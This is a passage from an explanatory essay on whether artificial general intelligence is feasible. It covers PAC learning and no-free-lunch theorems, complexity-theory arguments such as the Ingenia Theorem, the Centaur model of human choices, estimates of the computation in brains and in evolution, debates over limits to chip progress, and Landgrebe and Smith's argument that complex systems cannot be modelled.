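A small example shows what inductive bias can do. Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether Ana will accept an invitation. The researcher describes each invitation by 20 yes/no features, such as whether it is for a weekend, whether a friend is going and whether the event is outdoors, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible invitations. Suppose Ana's rule is a conjunction, which requires some features, forbids others and ignores the rest. For example, she might accept whenever the event is at a weekend, a friend is going and it is not outdoors. Each feature can be treated in three ways, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such rules.

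The researcher collects some of Ana's past decisions at random and picks any conjunction that agrees with all of them. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than 5% of invitations. A bad rule agrees with one random example with a probability below 0.95, and with m examples with a probability below 0.95ᵐ. The probability that any bad rule at all survives m examples is therefore below 3²⁰ × 0.95ᵐ. For this to be under 1%, it is enough that

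> m ≥ (20 ln 3 + ln 100) / 0.05 ≈ 532.

After 532 examples, the researcher can be 99% sure that her rule is at least 95% accurate, although she has seen only about one in 2,000 of the possible invitations. The rule is also easy to compute. She lists all 40 possible requirements (each feature present, each feature absent) and crosses out every one that an accepted invitation breaks. The remaining requirements form a rule that agrees with all her examples.

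Computer scientists call a guarantee of this kind "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The lecture slides *PAC learning, No-Free-Lunch theorem, uniform convergence, advanced Chernoff* (Garivier, 2024) give the standard definition. A class of rules is PAC learnable if one algorithm can reach any chosen accuracy and confidence from a number of examples that depends only on those two choices. It must do so for every rule in the class and every distribution of situations. So it doesn't matter what sort of invitations Ana gets, as long as the researcher tests her rule on the same sort.

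A guarantee that covers every distribution is often pessimistic about a particular one. *A Theory of Universal Learning*, by Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, makes this point about learning curves, which plot a method's error against the number of examples. PAC theory bounds only the upper envelope of these curves, which is the error on the worst distribution for each number of examples. The curve for any one distribution may lie far below that envelope.

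Now suppose that Ana has no rule, but once tossed a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible invitations and has kept to the results ever since. The researcher can then learn nothing about any other invitation from the 532 examples, and can expect to be right about 50.03% of the time. To reach 95%, the researcher would have to see 90% of all possible invitations, about 944,000, and guess the rest. If every invitation were equally likely to turn up, seeing that many different ones would take about 2.4 million examples.

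### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the case of the coin tosses. All learning methods do equally badly on situations they have not seen when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning answers to situations, because for every assignment that makes a prediction right there is another that makes it wrong. A method can do better only if it has an inductive bias that happens to suit the world. The researcher's bias was to consider only conjunctions, which would have failed if Ana accepted whenever an odd number of certain features were present. A method that considered only odd-or-even rules would have needed about 370 examples in that case, but it would not have worked for conjunctions.

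Some people have taken these theorems as proof that AGI is impossible. *Response to Blake Richards* quotes a podcast on which Richards argued from them that no learning algorithm can be literally good at everything. He added that the theorems refer to all possible tasks. This caveat removes most of the difficulty, because nearly all possible tasks are like predicting Ana's coin tosses, which people can't do either.

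A method can also consider many more kinds of rules without needing much more data. If the researcher had considered a million classes of rules, each as large as the class of conjunctions, she would have needed only about 276 more examples, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. However, searching through all those rules might take far more computing.

The same calculation shows that the number of examples needed is not astronomical in the cases van Rooij and colleagues use in their proof, although the time it takes to find the program is. They write that scaling up to realistic situations would take astronomical amounts of resources, such as time and samples. In their proof, each situation has one right answer and a perfect program may exist. There are fewer than 2ᴷ⁺¹ programs of up to K binary digits, so the number of examples needed in these cases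 grows only in proportion to K. For a program of a million digits, it is about 14 million.

Gyges, who criticises the proof in *Counting Arguments and AI*, also misses this distinction. Gyges accuses van Rooij and colleagues of making a counting argument, which means inferring that nobody will find a possibility that works because almost none of them do. Creationists use the same reasoning to argue that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling them at random. The proteins with which people see red and green, for instance, are about 96% similar. Similarly, a phone's autocorrect works without checking every possible string of letters. This is a good reply to the group's figure of 10²⁷⁰ possible conversations, but Gyges mistakes that figure for the core of the argument, which is Hirahara's result. The structure in human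 behaviour isn't enough to answer that result, because Hirahara's hard cases can also have structure, in the form of a short, perfect rule. Whether the proof applies depends on whether human behaviour has the kind of structure that a fast method can find.

Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. Researchers believe that these networks learn easily from photographs because this bias suits the structure of natural images. Perhaps nobody will ever find a bias that suits human behaviour equally well, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that one can't exist. Such a proof would need premises about people as well as mathematics, because whether a bias suits human behaviour depends on how people behave.

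### Hard problems that people solve anyway

An earlier discouraging result in learning theory did not prevent neural networks from working in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with only three nodes, two that read all the inputs and one that combines their answers. Each node adds up its inputs, giving more weight to some than to others, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds fits every example in a given training set. Developers can still train networks with hundreds of billions of weights because they do not need a perfect fit and can use a far larger network than the smallest one that would do. Blum and Rivest themselves described a training task that is hard for one network but easier for a more powerful one.

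*Complexity no Bar to AI* collects similar cases from outside machine learning. Programs have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Other programs, which engineers use to check software and prove theorems, routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables and clauses.

Protein folding is a closer parallel to AI-by-Learning, because the successful method learned from examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard, even in a simplified model that places the chain on a grid. In an international blind test in 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbones of proteins with a typical error smaller than the width of a carbon atom. It had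 learned from the many structures that laboratories had already worked out.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of the kinds of protein that living things make, but it does not solve the NP-hard problem. A protein that couldn't settle into its shape in a reasonable time would be little use to an organism, so evolution has filtered out most of the hard cases. Something similar may be true of human behaviour, since each generation picks up its language and customs largely from examples, and a custom that nobody could learn would die out. This doesn't prove that a machine would find human behaviour easy to learn, because children may bring biases to the task that no machine has. But it is a reason to doubt that human behaviour resembles Hirahara's encrypted rules.

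Complexity theory can still matter in practice. *10 quick takes about AGI* dismisses its results as mainly facts about deterministic, fully general solutions. The Ingenia Theorem is harder to dismiss, because it allows for methods that use randomness and for very rough approximations. It also covers methods that do well in typical situations and badly in rare ones, because it measures accuracy over situations drawn at random. The theorem doesn't rule out a specialised method, one that works on some distributions and fails on others. AlphaFold 2 is specialised in this sense, and a method for learning human behaviour could be too.

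### Behaviour that nobody can learn

Some simple rules seem to be unlearnable. A cryptographic hash function is a program that turns any text into a string of binary digits that looks random. Suppose Ana types each invitation into one, together with a secret password, and accepts if the first digit is 1. Her rule is short and takes a fraction of a second to apply. Yet as far as anyone knows, no feasible amount of computing would let someone without the password predict her next answer better than a coin toss, even after seeing millions of earlier ones. Much of modern cryptography depends on functions like this.

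Since Ana is human, some human behaviour is then unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers whether this could rescue the proof, using the example of a one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random secret key of the same length. If the pad is missing from the data, no person or machine can learn to predict what someone will write with it. But this is not a natural or interesting thing to want to learn, and learning will fail whenever someone chooses the data to be as unhelpful as possible.

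A more promising repair would start from the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, including those that are hard to learn from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because human working memory is small. For long calculations they use pen and paper. If the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the task may become as artificial as predicting the one-time pad. He also points out that when people carry out an algorithm this complex, somebody has probably already written computer code for it. A machine that had the code for the hash function and Ana's password could answer invitations exactly as she does. There is no such code for human behaviour in general, and Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has shown it could be written. But anyone repairing the proof would still have to find behaviour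 that is worth learning and is hard to learn even from complete records.

### A test on 60,000 people

Proving a theorem about the human distribution requires a mathematical definition of it. Guerzhoy suggests that researchers might be able to study it by experiment instead. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published something close to a direct test, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in *Nature*.

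The researchers collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. The tasks included gambling, memory, sorting things into categories and learning which option gives the highest reward. They rewrote each person's session as a transcript in plain English. They then took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session. They called the result Centaur and tested it on participants whose data they had left out of the training.

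The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. The last column converts each score back into a typical probability.

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, each designed for a particular kind of task | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

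Guessing between two options would score 0.69, or 50%, and guessing among more options would do worse. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in almost every experiment. It also worked on altered and unfamiliar tasks. One game's story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, another task gained a third option, and a test of logical reasoning was unlike anything in the extra training.

Psychologists have criticised Centaur heavily, mostly as a theory of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose option J. Centaur tended to keep predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relies more on patterns in the sequences of choices than on understanding the task.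 In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicts people's choices well, but that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from theirs.

These are serious faults in a simulated human being. The one Namazova and colleagues found is the most relevant here, because AI-by-Learning requires a program to produce behaviour, not just predict it. But AI-by-Learning sets a far lower standard than the critics do. Its definition doesn't work for many of these experiments, because it counts a response as human-like if a person might give it. When people choose between two gambles, some pick each one, so every response is human-like and no program can beat chance. Centaur's score is more demanding in such cases, because it depends on how likely each choice is.

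Van Rooij and Guest could fairly answer that psychology experiments are well-circumscribed tasks, and they already accept that machines can predict or imitate people on those. Centaur's results don't show that anyone could extend it to the whole of human life. But they do count against the claim that existing systems can't do even slightly better than chance, since Centaur did so in 160 experiments for people who weren't in its training data.

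### Imitating people and matching them

The theorem is only about imitating people, and a machine can fail at that by outperforming them. When Centaur recalls 256 digits, it is a poor imitation of a person because its memory is better. By the same standard, a chess program is worse if it plays a brilliant move that no person would have found. AGI, in the sense of a machine that can handle the tasks people handle, requires good answers, whether or not a person would have given them.

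A developer who wants good answers can use more than records of human behaviour. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess from only the rules and games against itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives examples of engineers who changed the problem to suit the machine, by fitting self-driving cars with laser sensors that no driver has, or by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots can always locate themselves. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. Their imperfect shortcuts would only need to be better than the ones people inherited from evolution.

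Dr. Ingenia also learns only from samples, whereas an engineer can ask questions. In 1987 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can quickly identify any finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, if it can choose inputs, see how the machine responds, and have its guesses corrected. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that a learner with only random examples cannot do this quickly if standard cryptography is secure. Questions don't always help, and would not reveal Ana's password, for example. But a proof about learning from samples doesn't automatically cover a learner that can experiment.

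On the broadest definition of AGI, a machine must have every human ability, including the ability to behave like a person. If learning to imitate people were intractable, learning to do everything they can do would be intractable too. This defence of the theorem still depends on the missing proof that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions. Even with that proof, it would not rule out a machine that could run a laboratory, learn a trade and prove new theorems, but could never pass for a person.

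## How much computing does it take to make a human mind?

Every healthy human brain has the abilities that AGI is supposed to have, and it runs on about 20 watts, a third of what an old-fashioned light bulb uses. Evolution produced the brain without a designer, and children learn to talk within a few years. Many people accept the existence argument, which holds that human-level intelligence must be possible to make because nature has already made it.

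The argument shows that a physical system of modest size can do what people do, which even someone who denies that brains compute can accept. It doesn't settle whether a computer could run a detailed model of a brain. It also doesn't show that engineers can find a suitable program in a reasonable time, which the Ingenia Theorem is meant to rule out. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks both that brains are ordinary physical systems and that producing one is intractable.

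Guerzhoy argues that anyone who holds both views must accept either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would rather doubt that P is smaller than NP, as a minority of computer scientists do, than believe in such an unlikely event.

The dilemma can be avoided, because evolution needed to succeed only once, and its success on Earth may have taken a feasible amount of computing. Luck is also harder to dismiss than it seems, for a reason Guerzhoy himself mentions. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, its members will find that it arose on theirs, so people's existence tells them little about the odds.

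In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect could not explain. Crows and octopuses are good at solving problems, and their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived more than 500 million years ago and probably resembled a worm. People would exist whether or not octopuses had become intelligent, so at least part of the path to human intelligence seems not to have been a fluke. The last part could still have been one, since neither animal has anything like human language.

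More than 100 million children are born every year, and nearly all of them learn to talk, so their learning can't depend on an exponentially unlikely event. If such an event did happen, it happened while the brain was evolving.

### Did evolution face Dr. Ingenia's problem?

Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce a given pattern of behaviour from examples of it, whereas evolution's products only had to survive and leave offspring. "Human-like" describes how one line of them turned out to behave. That outcome doesn't show that a pattern specified in advance is easy to reproduce. Evolution therefore did not solve AI-by-Learning, and van Rooij and colleagues can accept without contradiction that it produced people.

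Evolution had other advantages over Dr. Ingenia. It worked on one planet, whereas her method must cope with every distribution. Each organism was also an experiment in the real environment, while she can only collect more samples. But evolution searched blindly, and she may use any method she likes.

An engineer who wants a capable machine, whether or not it resembles a person, is in a situation closer to evolution's than to Dr. Ingenia's. Evolution's success is therefore more encouraging for this engineer than for someone trying to imitate people.

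A child, who learns a language and customs largely from examples, has a task much more like Dr. Ingenia's. Since children succeed, learning human behaviour is feasible for a learner that starts with the right brain. A defender of the theorem could reply that finding that starting point is intractable. But evolution did find it, so the defender must accept Guerzhoy's dilemma or say that finding it was feasible in Earth's case. If it was, a proof that it is infeasible for engineers would need a further premise about how they differ from evolution.

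### Easy to run and hard to find

The tractable cognition thesis holds that people's mental abilities are limited to what they can compute in a realistic time. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that the thesis rests on the observation that people are finite. Cognitive scientists rely on the thesis when they reject a theory because it would require people to solve an intractable problem.

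Marcello Frixione proposed a version of the thesis in 2001, and van Rooij developed it in 2008. She argued that the usual definition of "tractable" is too strict for the purpose, because some problems are hard only when a particular feature is large. Suppose a method for planning a day takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the number of possible activities and k is the number of appointments that can't move. With 1,000 activities and ten fixed appointments, it takes about a million steps. The problem is hard in general, but people with few fixed appointments could solve it. Learning human behaviour may be tractable for the same reason, if some feature that makes it hard in general happens to be small in people.

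Van Rooij and colleagues can accept the thesis, because their theorem is about how hard it is to find a mind, not how hard it is to run one. Similarly, a safe takes seconds to open with the combination, but finding the combination may take years. This raises the question of how evolution found the human mind.

Three of the people behind the theorem had studied a version of that question four years earlier. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, looked at three theories of how people manage to decide quickly:

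- People make the best choice they can after allowing for the cost of thinking about it.
- People use a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, each suited to certain situations.
- The mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each of which handles one kind of problem and ignores most of the available information.

According to all three theories, evolution designed minds so that thinking is tractable. Rich and colleagues asked how hard it would be for evolution to do this. Their formal problem consists of a set of situations, a set of possible actions and a score between 0 and 1 for how good each action is in each situation. Evolution must find a mind of the given type whose average score is at least some minimum, which can be low but must be above zero.

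They proved that this is NP-hard for each of the three theories, by reduction from a puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets. For example, a teacher has 30 pupils and a list of permitted groups of three, and must work out whether some ten groups from the list include every pupil exactly once. A fast way of evolving toolboxes or modules would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

The reverse is true of the classical theory that people consider every possible action and choose the best. A short, fixed program can do this, so evolution could easily produce one, but running it would take astronomically long. Rich and colleagues conclude that the three newer theories move the difficulty of acting sensibly in a complicated world from the mind to evolution, rather than removing it.

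In reply to the natural objection that evolution is random and has no goal, Rich and colleagues say they never assumed otherwise. Complexity theorists believe that random search can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either, and adding cultural evolution doesn't help.

Still, a working mind of some kind did evolve. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world must be somehow "friendly", perhaps to evolution as well as to thinking, in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved. They admit that this is not yet an explanation. Guerzhoy's criticism of the Ingenia Theorem rests on a similar idea. If the world was friendly enough for blind variation to produce a mind, it may be friendly enough for engineers to produce one, though a world can suit one kind of search and not another.

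### How fast does a brain compute?

None of these results gives a number of operations. Researchers usually estimate one by starting from the brain. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, collected the available estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He measured computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

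One method is to count the signals in the brain. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

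Another method starts with a part of the nervous system whose work computers can already do. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina's detection of edges and movement with about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and nobody knows whether it does.

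The brain's energy use sets an upper limit on how much it can compute. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't exceed that many FLOP/s.

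Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. He added that someone would also have to write the right software. Copying a brain in detail, which the estimate doesn't cover, could take far more computing.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's rate of computation as a good upper bound for what an AGI would need. It also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks human-level AGI would need very little computing, and a public forecast that put the requirement orders of magnitude above the essay's own estimate. The brain's rate is an upper bound only if the AGI's algorithm is at least as efficient as the brain's. A less efficient algorithm might need any amount of computing.

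### Thirty years of thinking

A person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it has done about 10²⁴ FLOP by then. This is a rough estimate of the computation it takes to learn everything a person learns by age 30, and developers can compare it with the computation it takes to train a language model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in its 2026 overview, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares this with the computation a human brain would do in 30 years, using different estimates of the brain's speed.

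| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | 30 years of life (FLOP) | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

Developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, so most figures are outside estimates based on the hardware or the model's test scores. When Epoch AI checked its estimates from test scores against models whose training compute was known, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain, which is a factor of 10,000. Newer models have probably used more computing than Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

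Developers seem to have enough raw computing power for one human lifetime of learning, unless the brain is much faster than most estimates suggest. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI (2026) knows of has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the data centre could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes at full speed.

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten lifetimes of human brain computation on the middle estimate. GPT-4, from 2023, used about 20 lifetimes' worth and still made mistakes that no adult would. Enough computation does not guarantee human-level AI, because developers also need a good method for using it. A sceptic can fairly take these figures as a sign that the brain's learning method is far better than the ones developers use. Counting operations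 does not show how much data people and machines need, which is a related question.

The calculation also treats all operations as equal. A brain keeps its memory next to its processing, at the synapses, while a computer spends much of its time and energy fetching numbers from memory. The 10²⁴ FLOP include computation for sleeping, breathing and walking, most of which a language model does not have to learn. A training run also needs to succeed only once, because a developer can copy the finished model onto thousands of machines, while every child has to learn from the start.

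### What it would cost to repeat evolution

The lifetime estimate's most serious omission is the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the newborn brain. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for it in a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting.

She assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny worm, which does about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they would have done 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The first neurons appeared perhaps a billion years ago, which is a few times 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total over that time comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

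A computation of 10⁴¹ FLOP is far out of reach. The world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Running at full speed, all of these chips together would take about 160 billion years to finish it, more than ten times the age of the universe.

Cotra's estimate could be much too low. It covers the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. If human intelligence evolved by luck, a developer might also have to repeat evolution many times before getting it again. But the estimate could also be much too high, because evolution selected for any trait that helped animals survive and reproduce, including strong shells and large litters, rather than for intelligence in particular. Breeders who select for one trait can change a species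 in decades, and engineers can also design parts, test them separately and reuse the ones that work.

Together, the two estimates give a rough idea of how much computing a human mind takes, which the Ingenia Theorem leaves open. With an evolved starting point, learning to be a person takes something like 10²⁴ FLOP. Finding the starting point as well takes up to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, if evolution was not unusually lucky and the surroundings take little computing to simulate. Both figures are tiny beside the 10²⁷⁰ conversations that van Rooij and colleagues counted. Whether engineers can afford to build AGI depends on how much of evolution's work they can skip, which cannot be determined from the theorem or these estimates.

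### What physics allows

Computers could become far more energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about 700 watts to do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation on two numbers erases many bits, but even if it erased 10,000, the chip would be using more than 20,000 times the minimum energy. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it.

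In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast any computer could be. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one state to another. If a computer with a mass of one kilogram turned all its mass into energy, it could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a computer would resemble a nuclear explosion, so it isn't a practical design. The calculation shows that physics would allow even the 10⁴¹ operations of Cotra's estimate, but not that engineers could build a machine to do them.

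At the efficiency of an H100, those operations would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in about 13,000 years. If each operation instead erased one bit at Landauer's minimum, the limit set by physics, they would take about half the energy that the world consumes in a year.

Limits of this sort can be misleading because they include the arithmetic but not the energy needed to move data. One commenter on *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* called its discussion of physical limits naive because moving bits now takes more energy than the logic operations, according to the commenter. The best-known recent argument that AGI is physically out of reach starts from the same fact.

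### Are the chips about to stop improving?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let people run large AI models on cheaper hardware, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. He criticizes people who predict AGI for treating computing as an abstract idea. A real processor has to bring distant information together before using it, and he says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. A chip's larger memory caches are slower than its small ones, although they use the same technology, because the data have farther to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for memory. He says nearly all of a modern chip's area is memory, and that a chip with far more arithmetic capacity would be useless because the memory couldn't keep up.

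He then argues that AI is running out of easy improvements. In his view, steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI developers could keep up while graphics chips, or GPUs, were also improving exponentially. But he thinks GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that later gains came from changes that work only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and further gains from scaling to become physically infeasible after one or two more years.

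Dettmers also has a demanding definition of AGI that includes physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He thinks that data for training robots are too expensive to collect. Factories already have specialised machines, and he would rather fold his own laundry than let a robot do it badly. These are reasons to think that a general-purpose robot would not be worth its price, but they don't show that it would be impossible to build. He doesn't doubt that AI is useful, and he later revealed that a model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictation.

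A week later Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the company Together AI, replied that developers were far from the limits of the chips they had. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his post, says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that systems answering users often use less than 10%. Fu expected large gains from better software and from training with 4-bit numbers. He added that the models of the time were trained on old hardware, and that the results of using clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips were not yet known.

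By Fu's figures, developers have more time before they reach the limit, but the limit remains. Using 100% of the hardware's capacity instead of 20% would make training five times cheaper, and nobody reaches 100%. According to Epoch AI, the computing that goes into the largest language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, so even perfect software would provide only one year's growth. Some of the capacity is also idle because, as Dettmers said, the arithmetic units are waiting for data.

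A year of evidence has gone against Dettmers's claim about chips. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports an Epoch AI finding that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, though Dettmers could answer that this is the last of the one-off tricks. Epoch AI also found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The newer hardware therefore improved most where Dettmers expected a limit.

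Overall growth has slowed but continues. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant, and it thought they might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, entered the sales figures.

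These numbers reflect more chips as well as better ones, so they are consistent with Dettmers's point about cost and in some ways support it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and it expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, so once developers reach the limit, they will depend more heavily on buying chips. Epoch AI concludes that continued scaling would eventually require an economic transformation.

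Dettmers applies the same reasoning to people. He writes that a primate's diet predicts very accurately how many neurons it has, and that cooking gave humans enough energy for more. He thinks human brains can't grow any further because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support larger brains for both herself and her baby. If he is right, the limit comes from how much mothers can digest, which doesn't apply to data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre has as much power as 50 million human brains use. If a company could build a mind only a thousandth as energy-efficient as a person's, that would be enough power to run 50,000 of them.

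## Can a brain be modelled well enough to run on a computer?

Running a brain on a computer requires knowing what to run, as well as having a fast enough machine. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that nobody will ever know this, and that AGI is therefore impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, Cognotekt, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, applies it to large language models and adds material on practical skills.

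Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain that the argument has nothing to do with the speed of computers. Nor does it depend on anything non-physical in the mind, since they are strict materialists. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by one of Smith's colleagues at Buffalo, breaks the book's argument into steps, which amount to this:

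1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. Engineers could match it only by writing software that emulates that system.
3. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts what it will do.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The claim that emulation is the only route matters a great deal, because Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI includes any machine that copes with the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do, whether or not it copies a brain.

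### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. They call a nuclear reactor a logic system because engineers can calculate what it will do, even though it has a great many parts. If it gets out of control, it becomes a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems and think that living things have all of them. Simon (2024) explains the seven in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, and the table adds an everyday example of each.

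| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving make-up | Parts, and kinds of part, come and go | A circle of friends over 20 years |
| Element-dependent interactions | What a part does to another depends on what kind of part it is | Yeast makes dough rise, and salt slows it down |
| Force overlay | Several physical forces act at once | Gravity pulls a falling leaf down while the air pushes it about |
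| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling | Soup on a lit stove |
| Context-dependence | The system changes with its surroundings | A joke that works at a party and not at a funeral |
| Chaos | Tiny differences grow into large ones | Two nearly identical shots in pinball |
| Non-ergodicity | An average over many cases doesn't show what happens to one case over time | A gambler's savings |

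Some of these properties give a system a changing phase space, which means that the set of all states it could be in changes. The phase space of chess is fixed in advance because the rules determine every possible position. On a street, however, new things can become possible. Someone in 1890 who tried to list everything that could happen there would have left out a driver checking a phone. Equations written for the old possibilities may not cover the new ones.

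Landgrebe and Smith now rely most on the property of non-ergodicity. They illustrate it with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin toss multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average gain is 5% a round, but a gambler who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, of her money. If she starts with €100 and plays 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about €13,000, because a few extremely lucky gamblers win huge sums, while the typical outcome is 52 cents.

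The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model. One line of arithmetic gives the typical outcome, and a short program can simulate the game any number of times. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't prevent modelling. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this example is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say lack the recurrent patterns a model would need. That is a much stronger claim, and it can't be true of everything people do. People follow rules of grammar, for instance, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that language models produce mostly correct syntax.

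### Must the model be perfect?

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only what nobody can do with present mathematics. They say they mean impossibility of the same kind as in the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. Instead, they go through existing methods and find each one inadequate. They say a better method would require a revolution in mathematics more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled this out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, yet their descendants invented it.

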